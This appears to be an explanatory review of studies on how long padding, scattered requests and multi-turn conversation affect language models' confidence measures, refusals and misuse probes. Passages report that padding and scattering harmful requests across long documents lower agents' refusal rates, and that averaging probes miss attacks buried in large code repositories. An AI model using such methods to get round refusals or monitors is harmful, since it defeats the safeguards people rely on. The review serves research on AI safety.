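A measure that is unaffected by length is not necessarily useful. In the main experiments of Braun and colleagues, on four benchmarks and three models, the probability of the first token had an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. A-cone did better. It measures how far the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning points in directions associated with words of doubt. The paper's full method, U-Lens, multiplies A-cone by average entropy and reached 0.71. But padding dilutes average entropy, and the padding test covered only A-cone, so U-Lens may be less steady than A-cone when the input is padded.

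In ordinary use, the length of an output helps predict whether it is right. The median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.69. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.52. A measure that treats short reasoning as a sign of confidence could therefore work well until somebody adds irrelevant text to the input. Based on the results of Rodionov and colleagues, the reasoning would then get shorter and less accurate, while measured confidence would rise.

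### Refusals after 200,000 tokens

Padding can also change whether a model refuses a harmful task. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues tested this in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. They used an easy version with detailed instructions so that lack of skill would not hide the effect of padding.

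They added up to 200,000 tokens of four kinds:

- **Random:** tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary
- **Non-relevant:** passages of fiction
- **Relevant:** encyclopedia and textbook passages on subjects related to the task
- **Multi-task:** descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The padding came either before or after the task description. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after it.

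| Model | Refusals, no padding | Refusals, long padding | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | About 40% | Score fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | About 10% or 40% | Score fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Slight dip, then a jump near its input limit | Score fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

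The paper gives two accounts of how far Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell. The abstract reports a drop from about 80% to about 10%, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original, which would be about 40%. The difference matters because a model that can do the harmful tasks is much safer if it refuses 40% of them than if it refuses 10%.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability when the padding came before the task, possibly because the instructions were then closer to the point where the model had to act. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by relevant text, random tokens and other tasks. Only the fiction is clearly neutral. Relevant text, such as an article about propaganda, may make a disinformation task look more suspicious, and the padding made of other tasks includes other harmful requests.

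### Caution or confusion

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. Refusals explain only part of this drop, since the share of tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63. Its score on harmless tasks also fell by about half, and multiplying the two factors gives 0.32, close to the observed third. The calculation is rough because a model can earn partial credit before it refuses, but it suggests that the model refused more often and also did worse on the tasks it attempted.

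Some of the refusals may result from confusion. The prompt in this test ends with a long stream of meaningless text, and a reply such as "I can't help with this" could be a response to that text. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its abilities kept declining, which is hard to explain as caution. It would help to measure how much the same padding increases refusals of harmless tasks.

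Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless ones. It would be more worrying if a model began refusing less before its ability declined. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild version of this with up to 50,000 tokens, where it refused slightly less and scored higher on harmful tasks.

Some agents refused only after they had run a search or used another tool, so they had already carried out part of the task. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

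Random tokens are a poor imitation of real long inputs, which usually consist of documents, code and tool output. The study also covered only 44 distinct tasks and tested three of the models through an outside service that may apply its own filters. It is good evidence that padding can change refusal rates a lot, but a weak guide to the size of the change in a real product.

### Explicit and scattered requests in long documents

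Harmful requests inside longer documents give a different result. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, a document stated the whole request plainly. In the others, pieces of the request were scattered through the document, and the model had to infer the request from them. The final instruction was neutral in every case. The table gives the average share of safe outcomes.

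| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Scattered, three versions | 52–60% | 40–46% | 40–45% |

Length alone caused a 5-point drop when the request was explicit, and more than half of that came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Six of the 15 models showed no drop at 64,000 tokens. Scattering the request lowered scores by 40 to 48 points before the researchers added any text, and length then lowered them by another 12 to 15. Anyone who tested only long documents with scattered requests would therefore attribute the loss to length when most of it comes from scattering.

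The models could usually reconstruct harmless requests that the researchers had scattered in the same way, so finding the pieces was probably not the main problem. They seem to judge a request less reliably when they have to infer it. More reasoning improved the results but took more compute, and it did not close the gap.

The averages also hide opposite trends. Some models had more safe outcomes on scattered requests as the documents grew. This may not reflect better judgement. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully met the harmful aim, so a model that lost track of the pieces could also be scored as safe. As in the padded agent tasks, it is unclear whether a model was unwilling or unable to comply.

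### Detectors that miss long inputs

As well as relying on refusals, some developers run a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and flags likely misuse. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes that state anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. In some tests, they surrounded a request with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens.

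| Detector | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
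| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The short and long tests used different harmful requests, so they are not strictly paired. But the jump from 14% to 99% is far too large for the difference in requests to be the main cause.

The plain average fails for the same reason as the averaged confidence scores in *U-Space*. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens with a score of +2 each, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. After 900,000 tokens of ordinary code with a score of −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, and the alarm stays silent. A weighted average gives suspicious tokens more influence, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. (Kramár and colleagues describe the problem with this probe as too many alarms on long inputs, but their own results show the opposite.)

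Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids the dilution, because added code cannot lower the maximum. However, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high by accident, an input of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. One version of the highest-token probe missed no long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

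The best compromise is to take weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and use the highest one. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short request still stands out. This probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it performed nearly as well as the one trained on long inputs, which took 22 times the resources to train. Google used these findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

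When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more harmless inputs than attacks. If 100 of a million long inputs were attacks, the window probe would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 12,300 harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed about 8% of inputs, the combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

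## The same instructions spread over several turns

People often give chatbots instructions a piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects performance. They split complete instructions into pieces called *shards* and compared models' scores when they received everything at once with their scores when they received at most one shard per turn. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were sharded. A revised version of the paper (2026) won a best-paper award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

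### One problem in five messages

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will need. Since 8 melt per hour, he gains 12 per hour and needs 5 hours.

The sharded version has five messages, which the table gives in slightly shortened form.

| Shard | Message | Best answer so far |
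|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight? | Unknown |
| 2 | The fight is against his sister. | Unknown |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour. | Unknown |
| 4 | He wants 60. | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes. | 5 hours |

A model that answers "3 hours" after the fourth message has made no mistake, since nobody has mentioned melting yet. But that answer stays in the conversation, and the model may later adjust it instead of recalculating from the beginning. For example, it could reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

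Something similar happened when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in a man's pastries. Before they had told it what he baked, the model made up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and it kept revising them as the researchers supplied the real details. It eventually calculated 40,000 calories for his cinnamon rolls and, one turn later, 45,000 for his muffins. Its final answer was 45,000 instead of the correct total of 85,000.

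### Separating rewording from turn-taking

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising about 20 documents. Each task had roughly 100 instructions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model, instruction and version, over 200,000 in total.

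A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction, chose the shard that best fitted the conversation so far and reworded it lightly. Nobody told the tested models that the instructions would arrive in pieces. A tested model could attempt an answer at every turn and received the score of its best attempt, which gave the sharded version an advantage.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers added a version that lists all the shards in one message. If scores are lower with this list than with the original instruction, the cause is the rewording or information lost in the splitting. If scores are lower still in the sharded conversation, the further drop comes from spreading the instruction over several turns, because both versions contain the same shards.

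Models kept about 95% of their original score with the list and 61% in the sharded conversation, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over several turns. The 95% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers discarded instructions whose list version scored below 80% of the original. This sensibly removed shards that had lost information, but it may also hide some of the harm from ordinary rewording.

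Rewording mattered more in a study of questions that require combining several facts. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on 750 such questions and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. When models answered from memory, sharding lowered the average score from 23.0 to 19.0. Rewording accounted for 2.5 points of that drop and turn-taking for 1.5.

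When a keyword search supplied documents, rewording lowered performance by 11.7 points and turn-taking raised it by 5.2. Each new message triggered another search, which could find passages that the search on the full list had missed. Turn-taking can therefore help a system that gathers evidence during the conversation, though every search method still did worse overall in the sharded version.

Spreading a task over several turns does not always make the results worse. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate documents two sentences at a time, and neither lost any quality. Each new sentence leaves the earlier translation valid, whereas adding the detail that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

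### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N = 10 times, gave each run a score S from 0 to 100, and calculated

average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

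Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. These are the averages over the 15 models:

| Version | Share of original score kept | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 100% | 76 | 24 |
| All shards in one message | 95% | 75 | 26 |
| Sharded conversation | 61% | 65 | 50 |

The researchers conclude that models lose a little aptitude and a lot of reliability. However, their definitions make this pattern likely on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. With ten runs, an instruction has an aptitude of 100 if the model succeeds at least twice, and an unreliability of 100 if the model also fails at least twice. A model that succeeds eight times out of ten therefore gets the same two scores as one that succeeds twice.

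If a model's chance of success fell from 100% to 50% on every instruction, aptitude would stay near 100 and unreliability would rise from 0 to nearly 100. The results therefore show that models can still complete most of the tasks some of the time, but not that conversation merely adds noise to an unchanged ability.

Making the models less random did not make them reliable in sharded conversations. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user also at the lowest setting. A model's output can still vary slightly at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

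### Losses of 39%, 35% and 25 points

Laban and colleagues give three different figures for the size of the loss. One of these, 39%, is an average of relative losses. For each model and task, they divided the sharded score by the original score, then averaged these ratios over tasks and models to get 61%. A small loss in points can therefore have a large effect on the average. Claude 3 Haiku's score for summaries fell by only 10 points, from 11.6 to 1.6, but this is a relative loss of 86%.

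The introduction reports that average performance drops 25 points, from 90% to 65%, without defining the average. Those levels do not match the detailed results, where a plain average over models falls from about 67 to 40, or 27 points. A score of 90 is typical only of the stronger models on the four right-or-wrong tasks. A fall from 90 to 65 would be a relative loss of 28%.

The 35% comes from a figure in the 2025 version, although that version's abstract gave 39%. The revised version changed the number in the figure to 39%, so the 35% is probably left over from an earlier calculation.

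### Two messages are enough

Few people would take eight messages to describe a short task. To test less extreme cases, the researchers split each of 31 instructions into one to eight shards.

| Model | Measure | 1 shard | 2 shards | 8 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aptitude | 100 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | Unreliability | 19 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Aptitude | 90 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Unreliability | 32 | 45 | 56 |

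Both models became much less reliable when the instructions came in only two messages. Laban and colleagues conclude that how finely a user divides the instructions makes no major difference. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising after the second message. The instructions were also more complex than average, so splitting a simpler task in two may reduce reliability less.

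Early answers are one likely cause of lower scores. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This correlation doesn't establish that answering early lowers scores, since a model may answer early more often on the instructions it understands least.

Correct Python programs were 27% longer when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given all at once. This also suggests that models revise their earlier answers instead of starting over.

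### Restating the instructions

The researchers tried two ways of reminding a model what the user had asked for. One adds a recap of every shard at the end, and the other repeats all the earlier shards at every turn. The table gives average scores on the four tasks scored as right or wrong.

| Model | Original | All shards in one message | Sharded | Recap at the end | Repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
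| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating the shards recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Repetition is easier to use in practice because it doesn't require identifying the user's last message. The recap also has the advantage of indicating that the model's earlier answers were wrong.

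The recap contains the same shards as the single-message version, yet GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the single message. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by 14 points, even though the user had restated everything. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 18 points.

This supports the researchers' advice to start again when a conversation goes wrong. A user can ask the model to consolidate all the requests so far, then paste the result into a new chat. Telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised its average score only from 59.1 to 60.2.

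Handa and Azad had more success with restating in systems that search documents. Restating fully restored performance for search methods that first use a language model to extract names or keywords from the question. Other search methods recovered only part of the loss, probably because the reworded question still made a poor search query.

Software can also shorten the conversation automatically. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the chat history in the background and keeps what seems essential. This narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance across 13 models and removed up to 72% of the tokens in ten-turn dialogues.

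Another approach is to train the model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses a model's own single-turn answers as the target for its final reply in a conversation, and trains it to hold back from answering in earlier turns. The results suggest that training can largely close the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance when the only problem is that instructions arrive in pieces. They cover five models, with only about 100 test instructions per task.

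### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the project page for the original study, lists only the 39% figure.

The improvement may be even smaller than it looks. The original 39% loss compares the sharded version with the original instruction, while the new figure, according to The Decoder, compares it with a single message containing all the shards. Against that single message, the loss in the original study was about 36%.

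Li, Li and colleagues (2026) later used the same six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, also released after GPT-4o, lost more than it did, at 21.1 and 22.4 points. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original study, but results from the two studies are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and used the lowest randomness setting.

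Handa and Azad found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average when it could search documents. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, but its unreliability nearly doubled. An average can therefore barely change while the result of a single conversation becomes much harder to predict. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Misread intent or misleading replies?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They describe guessing early as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness. Problems start when the user replies with a fragment such as "He wants 60" and the model takes the lack of an objection as approval of its guess.

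In their account, the chance of a good response R to a conversation C depends on two abilities:

p(R | C) = Σ p(R | intent) × p(intent | C).

The first factor is the ability to carry out a clearly stated request, which they assume stays the same in a conversation. The second is the ability to work out what the user is requesting, which they think gets worse.

They tested this by adding a *mediator*, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. Before the test, another model compared a few failed conversations with the original instructions and wrote general rules for the mediator. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

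| Model | Original | Sharded | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's original average, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. A system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a plain summary raised it to 54.7. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply forgotten what the user said. The researchers also put the shards in a logical order, so a confusing order cannot explain the loss.

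GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score in this test, more than the 36% that GPT-4o lost on the same four tasks in the original study. This result conflicts with the modest improvement reported for newer models and suggests that the size of the loss depends a lot on the setup and on which models are tested.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out necessary information. That information is missing early in a conversation but not at the end, when the user has revealed every shard. The mediator works from the same conversation, with only some general rules added, so the conversation must already contain much of what the assistant needs.

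As further evidence, they cite a relative loss of about 60% that is nearly constant across models. In the original results, models kept roughly 60% of their score, so the loss is closer to 40%. The models are fairly similar, each keeping between 50% and 66%.

The mediator states the request in full and also hides the assistant's earlier replies, so the improvement could come from either change. The recap test helps separate them because it states the request in full but leaves the earlier replies in place. With the recap, both models still scored well below their single-message results. Misread intent can't easily explain this remaining loss, since the user has just spelled out the whole request.

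Li and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, whereas sharding had lowered scores by about 19 points on average.

That small average combines large gains and losses. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calling software tools but fell by 13.3 for Python, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Some of these differences may come from regenerating the answer. But in a check on 40 selected conversations with one model, removing the replies helped much more than regenerating the final answer with the replies in place.

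Both the intent-mismatch account and an explanation based on misleading replies can explain the two-message result. One incomplete message is enough for a model to misinterpret the task and then misread the next fragment, but a single early guess in its reply is also enough to mislead it. A better test would keep the two user messages and replace only the reply between them. If performance recovered fully, the reply would be the cause; otherwise, the way the model reads the messages would be the likelier one.

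### Unequal content before the last turn

The original instruction and the sharded conversation have the same content only after the final shard. Before then, the model has less information, and "3 hours" is a reasonable answer to the snowball problem. Even at the last turn, the two inputs are not identical, because the sharded conversation also contains the model's own replies.

Another limitation is that the user was simulated. Laban and colleagues think the tests underestimate the problem, because real users change their minds, misunderstand terms and may never provide all the information. But a real person who saw the model invent a chocolate croissant would probably object, which the simulated user rarely did, so it is hard to say whether the loss in ordinary conversations is larger or smaller than in the tests.

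The study measures unreliability as the spread of scores across ten separate conversations, which a user cannot see because they have only one conversation and usually no answer key. The researchers did not ask the models how sure they were, so the results cannot show whether confidence fell along with accuracy. In another study of information spread over several turns, confidence changed while accuracy stayed stable, so a change in one is a poor guide to the other.

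Self-consistency could miss the problem if a system resamples only the final reply, because every sample would follow the same early guess. Rerunning the whole conversation could avoid that guess, but the system would have to simulate the user's turns.

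## The same clues as a dialogue or as a summary

Spreading information over several turns can change a model's confidence even when its accuracy stays about the same. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models guess an object or a city from clues given either as a dialogue or as one short summary. The models were about equally accurate in both cases, but for one model a measure of confidence fell from 63% to 13%.

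### Guessing a city from four clues

One dialogue in the city game starts with these clues:

| Clue | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What continent is the city in? | Asia |
| 2 | Is the city coastal or inland? | Inland |
| 3 | What's the climate like? | Tropical |
| 4 | What region of the continent is it in? | Southeast Asia |

In the dialogue version, the questions appear as the model's messages and the answers as the user's, and the user then asks for a guess. In the summary version, a language model condenses the clues into a statement or two. For these four clues, the summary might read, "The city is inland, in Southeast Asia, and has a tropical climate." The answer is Bogor, in Indonesia, although Chiang Mai and Phnom Penh also fit the clues.

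To create the dialogues, the researchers gave one model a secret object or city and had it give clues to another model. After each clue, the second model guessed and indicated whether other answers were still possible. A dialogue ended when the second model guessed correctly and ruled out other answers. The researchers kept only the dialogues that reached this point, which left 226 objects and 223 cities, with seven or eight clues each on average. The tested models then read these fixed dialogues up to a given clue and made their own guess.

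A summary is meant to keep the dialogue's content, but it changes the wording and length as well as removing the turns. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether the summaries kept every clue. Their comparison also lacks a control like the one Laban and colleagues used, which listed all the shards in one message to separate the effect of rewording from that of turn-taking.

### Measuring confidence as clues arrive

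Dialogues differ in length, so Zhang and colleagues describe each turn by the fraction of the dialogue that the model has seen. The fourth of eight clues is at 0.5. They sort all turns into B stages by this fraction and compute an *information-level ECE*:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |average accuracy at the stage − average confidence at the stage|

Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, whereas InfoECE groups them by stage, so overconfidence and underconfidence within a stage can cancel out. Suppose that halfway through two dialogues, a model gives 90% confidence to a wrong guess in one and 10% to a right guess in the other. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 50%, so this stage adds nothing to InfoECE, although the ordinary ECE of these two answers would be 0.9.

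The researchers also expect confidence to rise as clues accumulate. They test this with *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of turns in a dialogue:

τ = (pairs in which the later confidence is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

If confidence goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.6 over four turns, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ is 1 when confidence rises at every turn and 0 when there is no overall trend.

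A τ of 1 is not quite the right target, because an ideal reasoner's confidence in its best guess rises on average but not after every clue. For example, someone who is 60% sure that the city is Jakarta, which is on the coast, and then learns that the city is inland should become less confident if they have no other strong candidate. A score that simply counted turns would also have a τ of 1.

### P(True) and P(Sufficient)

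Zhang and colleagues tested stated confidence, self-consistency, P(True) and their own measure, *P(Sufficient)*. P(True) is based on asking the model whether a proposed answer is true, and P(Sufficient) on asking whether the clues so far are enough to conclude that this answer is the correct one. The model should reply "no" if the clues allow other answers. P(Sufficient) is the probability it gives to "yes".

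Suppose ten cities fit the clues equally well. A guess is then right 10% of the time, so a calibrated P(True) is 0.1. The ideal P(Sufficient) is 0, even if the guess happens to be right, because the clues do not establish any answer. A perfect P(Sufficient) could have a calibration error because it is not strictly a confidence that the answer is correct.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B when the clues came as a dialogue, with InfoECE in percentage points:

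| Measure | InfoECE, objects | InfoECE, cities | τ, objects | τ, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59.6 | 65.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Self-consistency | 33.0 | 56.9 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| P(True) | 67.8 | 80.0 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.1 | 5.3 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

P(Sufficient) looks much better than the other measures, but the games favour it in two ways. The dialogues end when a guesser judges that no other answer fits, which is almost exactly what P(Sufficient) measures. Accuracy is also low, between 13% and 34% on average, so any measure that gives low confidence scores does well. A model that always stated a confidence of 0% would have an InfoECE roughly equal to its accuracy. That would beat every tested measure in five of the eight combinations of model and game, though not in those with Llama 70B.

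Self-consistency was usually the best-calibrated method on two sets of quiz questions, where someone who knows enough could identify the answer from the first clue alone. The comparison with summaries covers only the two guessing games.

### Stable accuracy and unstable confidence

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy differed between dialogues and summaries by less than 1 point on average. Neither form had a consistent advantage. The four examples they give differ by about 1 to 2 points. With summaries, accuracy on objects rose from 24.95% to 27.16% for Llama 8B and fell from 33.87% to 32.31% for Llama 70B. On cities, it rose from 16.31% to 17.29% for Qwen2.5 72B and fell from 12.74% to 11.69% for Qwen2.5 7B. For the average over all eight combinations of model and topic to be below 1 point, the other four must have differed by about half a point or less on average.

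Confidence changed much more:

| Model and game | Measure | Dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, objects | P(Sufficient) | 63.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, objects | P(Sufficient) | 34.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities | P(True) | 80.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities | Stated confidence | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Stated confidence | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, objects | Self-consistency | 42.7% | 49.0% |

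Summaries consistently lowered P(Sufficient), while the other measures rose in some cases and fell in others. A correction fitted on one form would therefore fail on the other. Qwen 7B guesses about 25% of the objects correctly, but its P(Sufficient) is far above that for dialogues and below it for summaries. Lowering all its scores to fit the dialogues would push the summary scores even further below its accuracy.

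### Which Llama model did summaries help?

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that summaries improved the calibration of P(Sufficient) for Llama 70B and worsened it for Llama 8B. They conclude that small models depend on the structure of a conversation, while large ones can use either form. However, the appendix figures for dialogues do not match those in the paper's main results:

| Game | Model named in the appendix | InfoECE, dialogue | InfoECE, summary | Main result for 8B, dialogue | Main result for 70B, dialogue |
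|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Llama 70B | 40.29 | 9.81 | 41.08 | 13.05 |
| Objects | Llama 8B | 6.99 | 24.57 | 41.08 | 13.05 |
| Cities | Llama 70B | 34.70 | 6.16 | 35.17 | 5.27 |
| Cities | Llama 8B | 3.82 | 9.41 | 35.17 | 5.27 |

The appendix seems to swap the labels for the 8B and 70B models. The figures labelled 70B are close to the main results for the 8B model, and those labelled 8B are closer to the main results for the 70B model.

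Other numbers in the paper support this. With summaries on objects, Llama 70B's average P(Sufficient) was 15.30% and its accuracy was 32.31%, a gap of 17 points. InfoECE cannot be much smaller than the gap between overall averages, so 24.57 is a plausible value for this model and 9.81 is not. The appendix also gives Llama 70B an InfoECE of 66.07 for P(True) on cities. That is close to the 66.14-point gap between Llama 8B's average P(True) (80.66%) and accuracy (14.52%) in the same game.

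Summaries therefore probably helped the 8B model and hurt the 70B model. A simpler explanation than model size is that summaries lower P(Sufficient), which helps a model whose score was too high. In dialogues about objects, Llama 70B's average score (34.8%) was already close to its accuracy (33.9%), so lowering the score much would worsen the match. The large Qwen model's scores on cities were too high, and its InfoECE there improved from 27.51 to 2.55 with summaries.

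### An exchange that adds nothing

Confidence could rise during a dialogue because the model has more information or merely because the dialogue is longer. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues replaced a dialogue's latest clue with a *placebo*, a question and answer that add nothing useful. In the city game, for example, one placebo establishes that the city has roads. In the object game, one placebo question is "Is it what it is?" The dialogues before and after a placebo are therefore a fairly strict example of inputs with the same content but different form.

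The table shows how much each measure changed, in percentage points, averaged over the four models and two games. The last column gives the size of the change regardless of direction.

| Measure | After a real clue | After a placebo | Size of change after a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Sufficient) | +8.1 | −7.3 | 7.7 |
| P(True) | +7.3 | +0.9 | 6.0 |
| Self-consistency | +5.8 | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| Stated confidence | +2.5 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
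| Stated confidence after reasoning | +4.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The average change in P(True) is small because large increases and decreases offset each other. For Qwen 72B on cities, a placebo raised P(True) by 14.61 points, from 51.98% to 66.59%, which is half the increase from a real clue. For Llama 8B on cities, a placebo raised it by 11.75 points, more than the 9.69 points from a real clue. In the object game, a placebo lowered P(True) for three of the four models.

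P(Sufficient) fell after a placebo in seven of the eight combinations. For Llama 70B on cities, it fell from 14.3% to 3.0%, whereas a real clue raised it to 27.6%. After a placebo, the earlier clues still narrow down the city as much as before, so the ideal change is zero. By that standard, P(Sufficient) was the least steady of the five measures, although Zhang and colleagues describe it in the abstract of their published paper as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation".

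P(Sufficient) was also the best at separating real clues from placebos, with a difference of about 15 points on average. One exception was Qwen 72B on cities, where a real clue lowered P(Sufficient) by 13.0 points and a placebo lowered it by 11.8. The difference could help a system judge whether the last question was useful. But if a system answers only when P(Sufficient) is above a fixed threshold, one pointless question could make it abstain.

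A placebo usually lowered P(Sufficient), so the number of turns alone probably doesn't explain why it is higher in dialogues than in summaries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a summary removes cues in the turn structure that the model uses to judge the evidence. The wording may also matter, since a phrase like "an inland, tropical city in Southeast Asia" makes it obvious that many cities fit. Putting the original questions and answers into a single message would test this.

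### Coin flips without rewording

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. It showed models up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. The flips came either all in one prompt or one per message, with the model's replies fixed as "Noted." Both versions ended with the total number of heads and tails so far.

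The correct probability depends only on those totals. If every bias is equally likely at the start, it is (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t flips. For example, 75 heads in 100 flips gives 76/102, or about 0.75. The researchers can therefore check each probability against an exact answer, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel out as they can in InfoECE.

The two versions led to visibly different probabilities in small models, and the difference shrank in larger ones. It was largest for Qwen2.5 3B, whose average error depended on how many flips each message contained:

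| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
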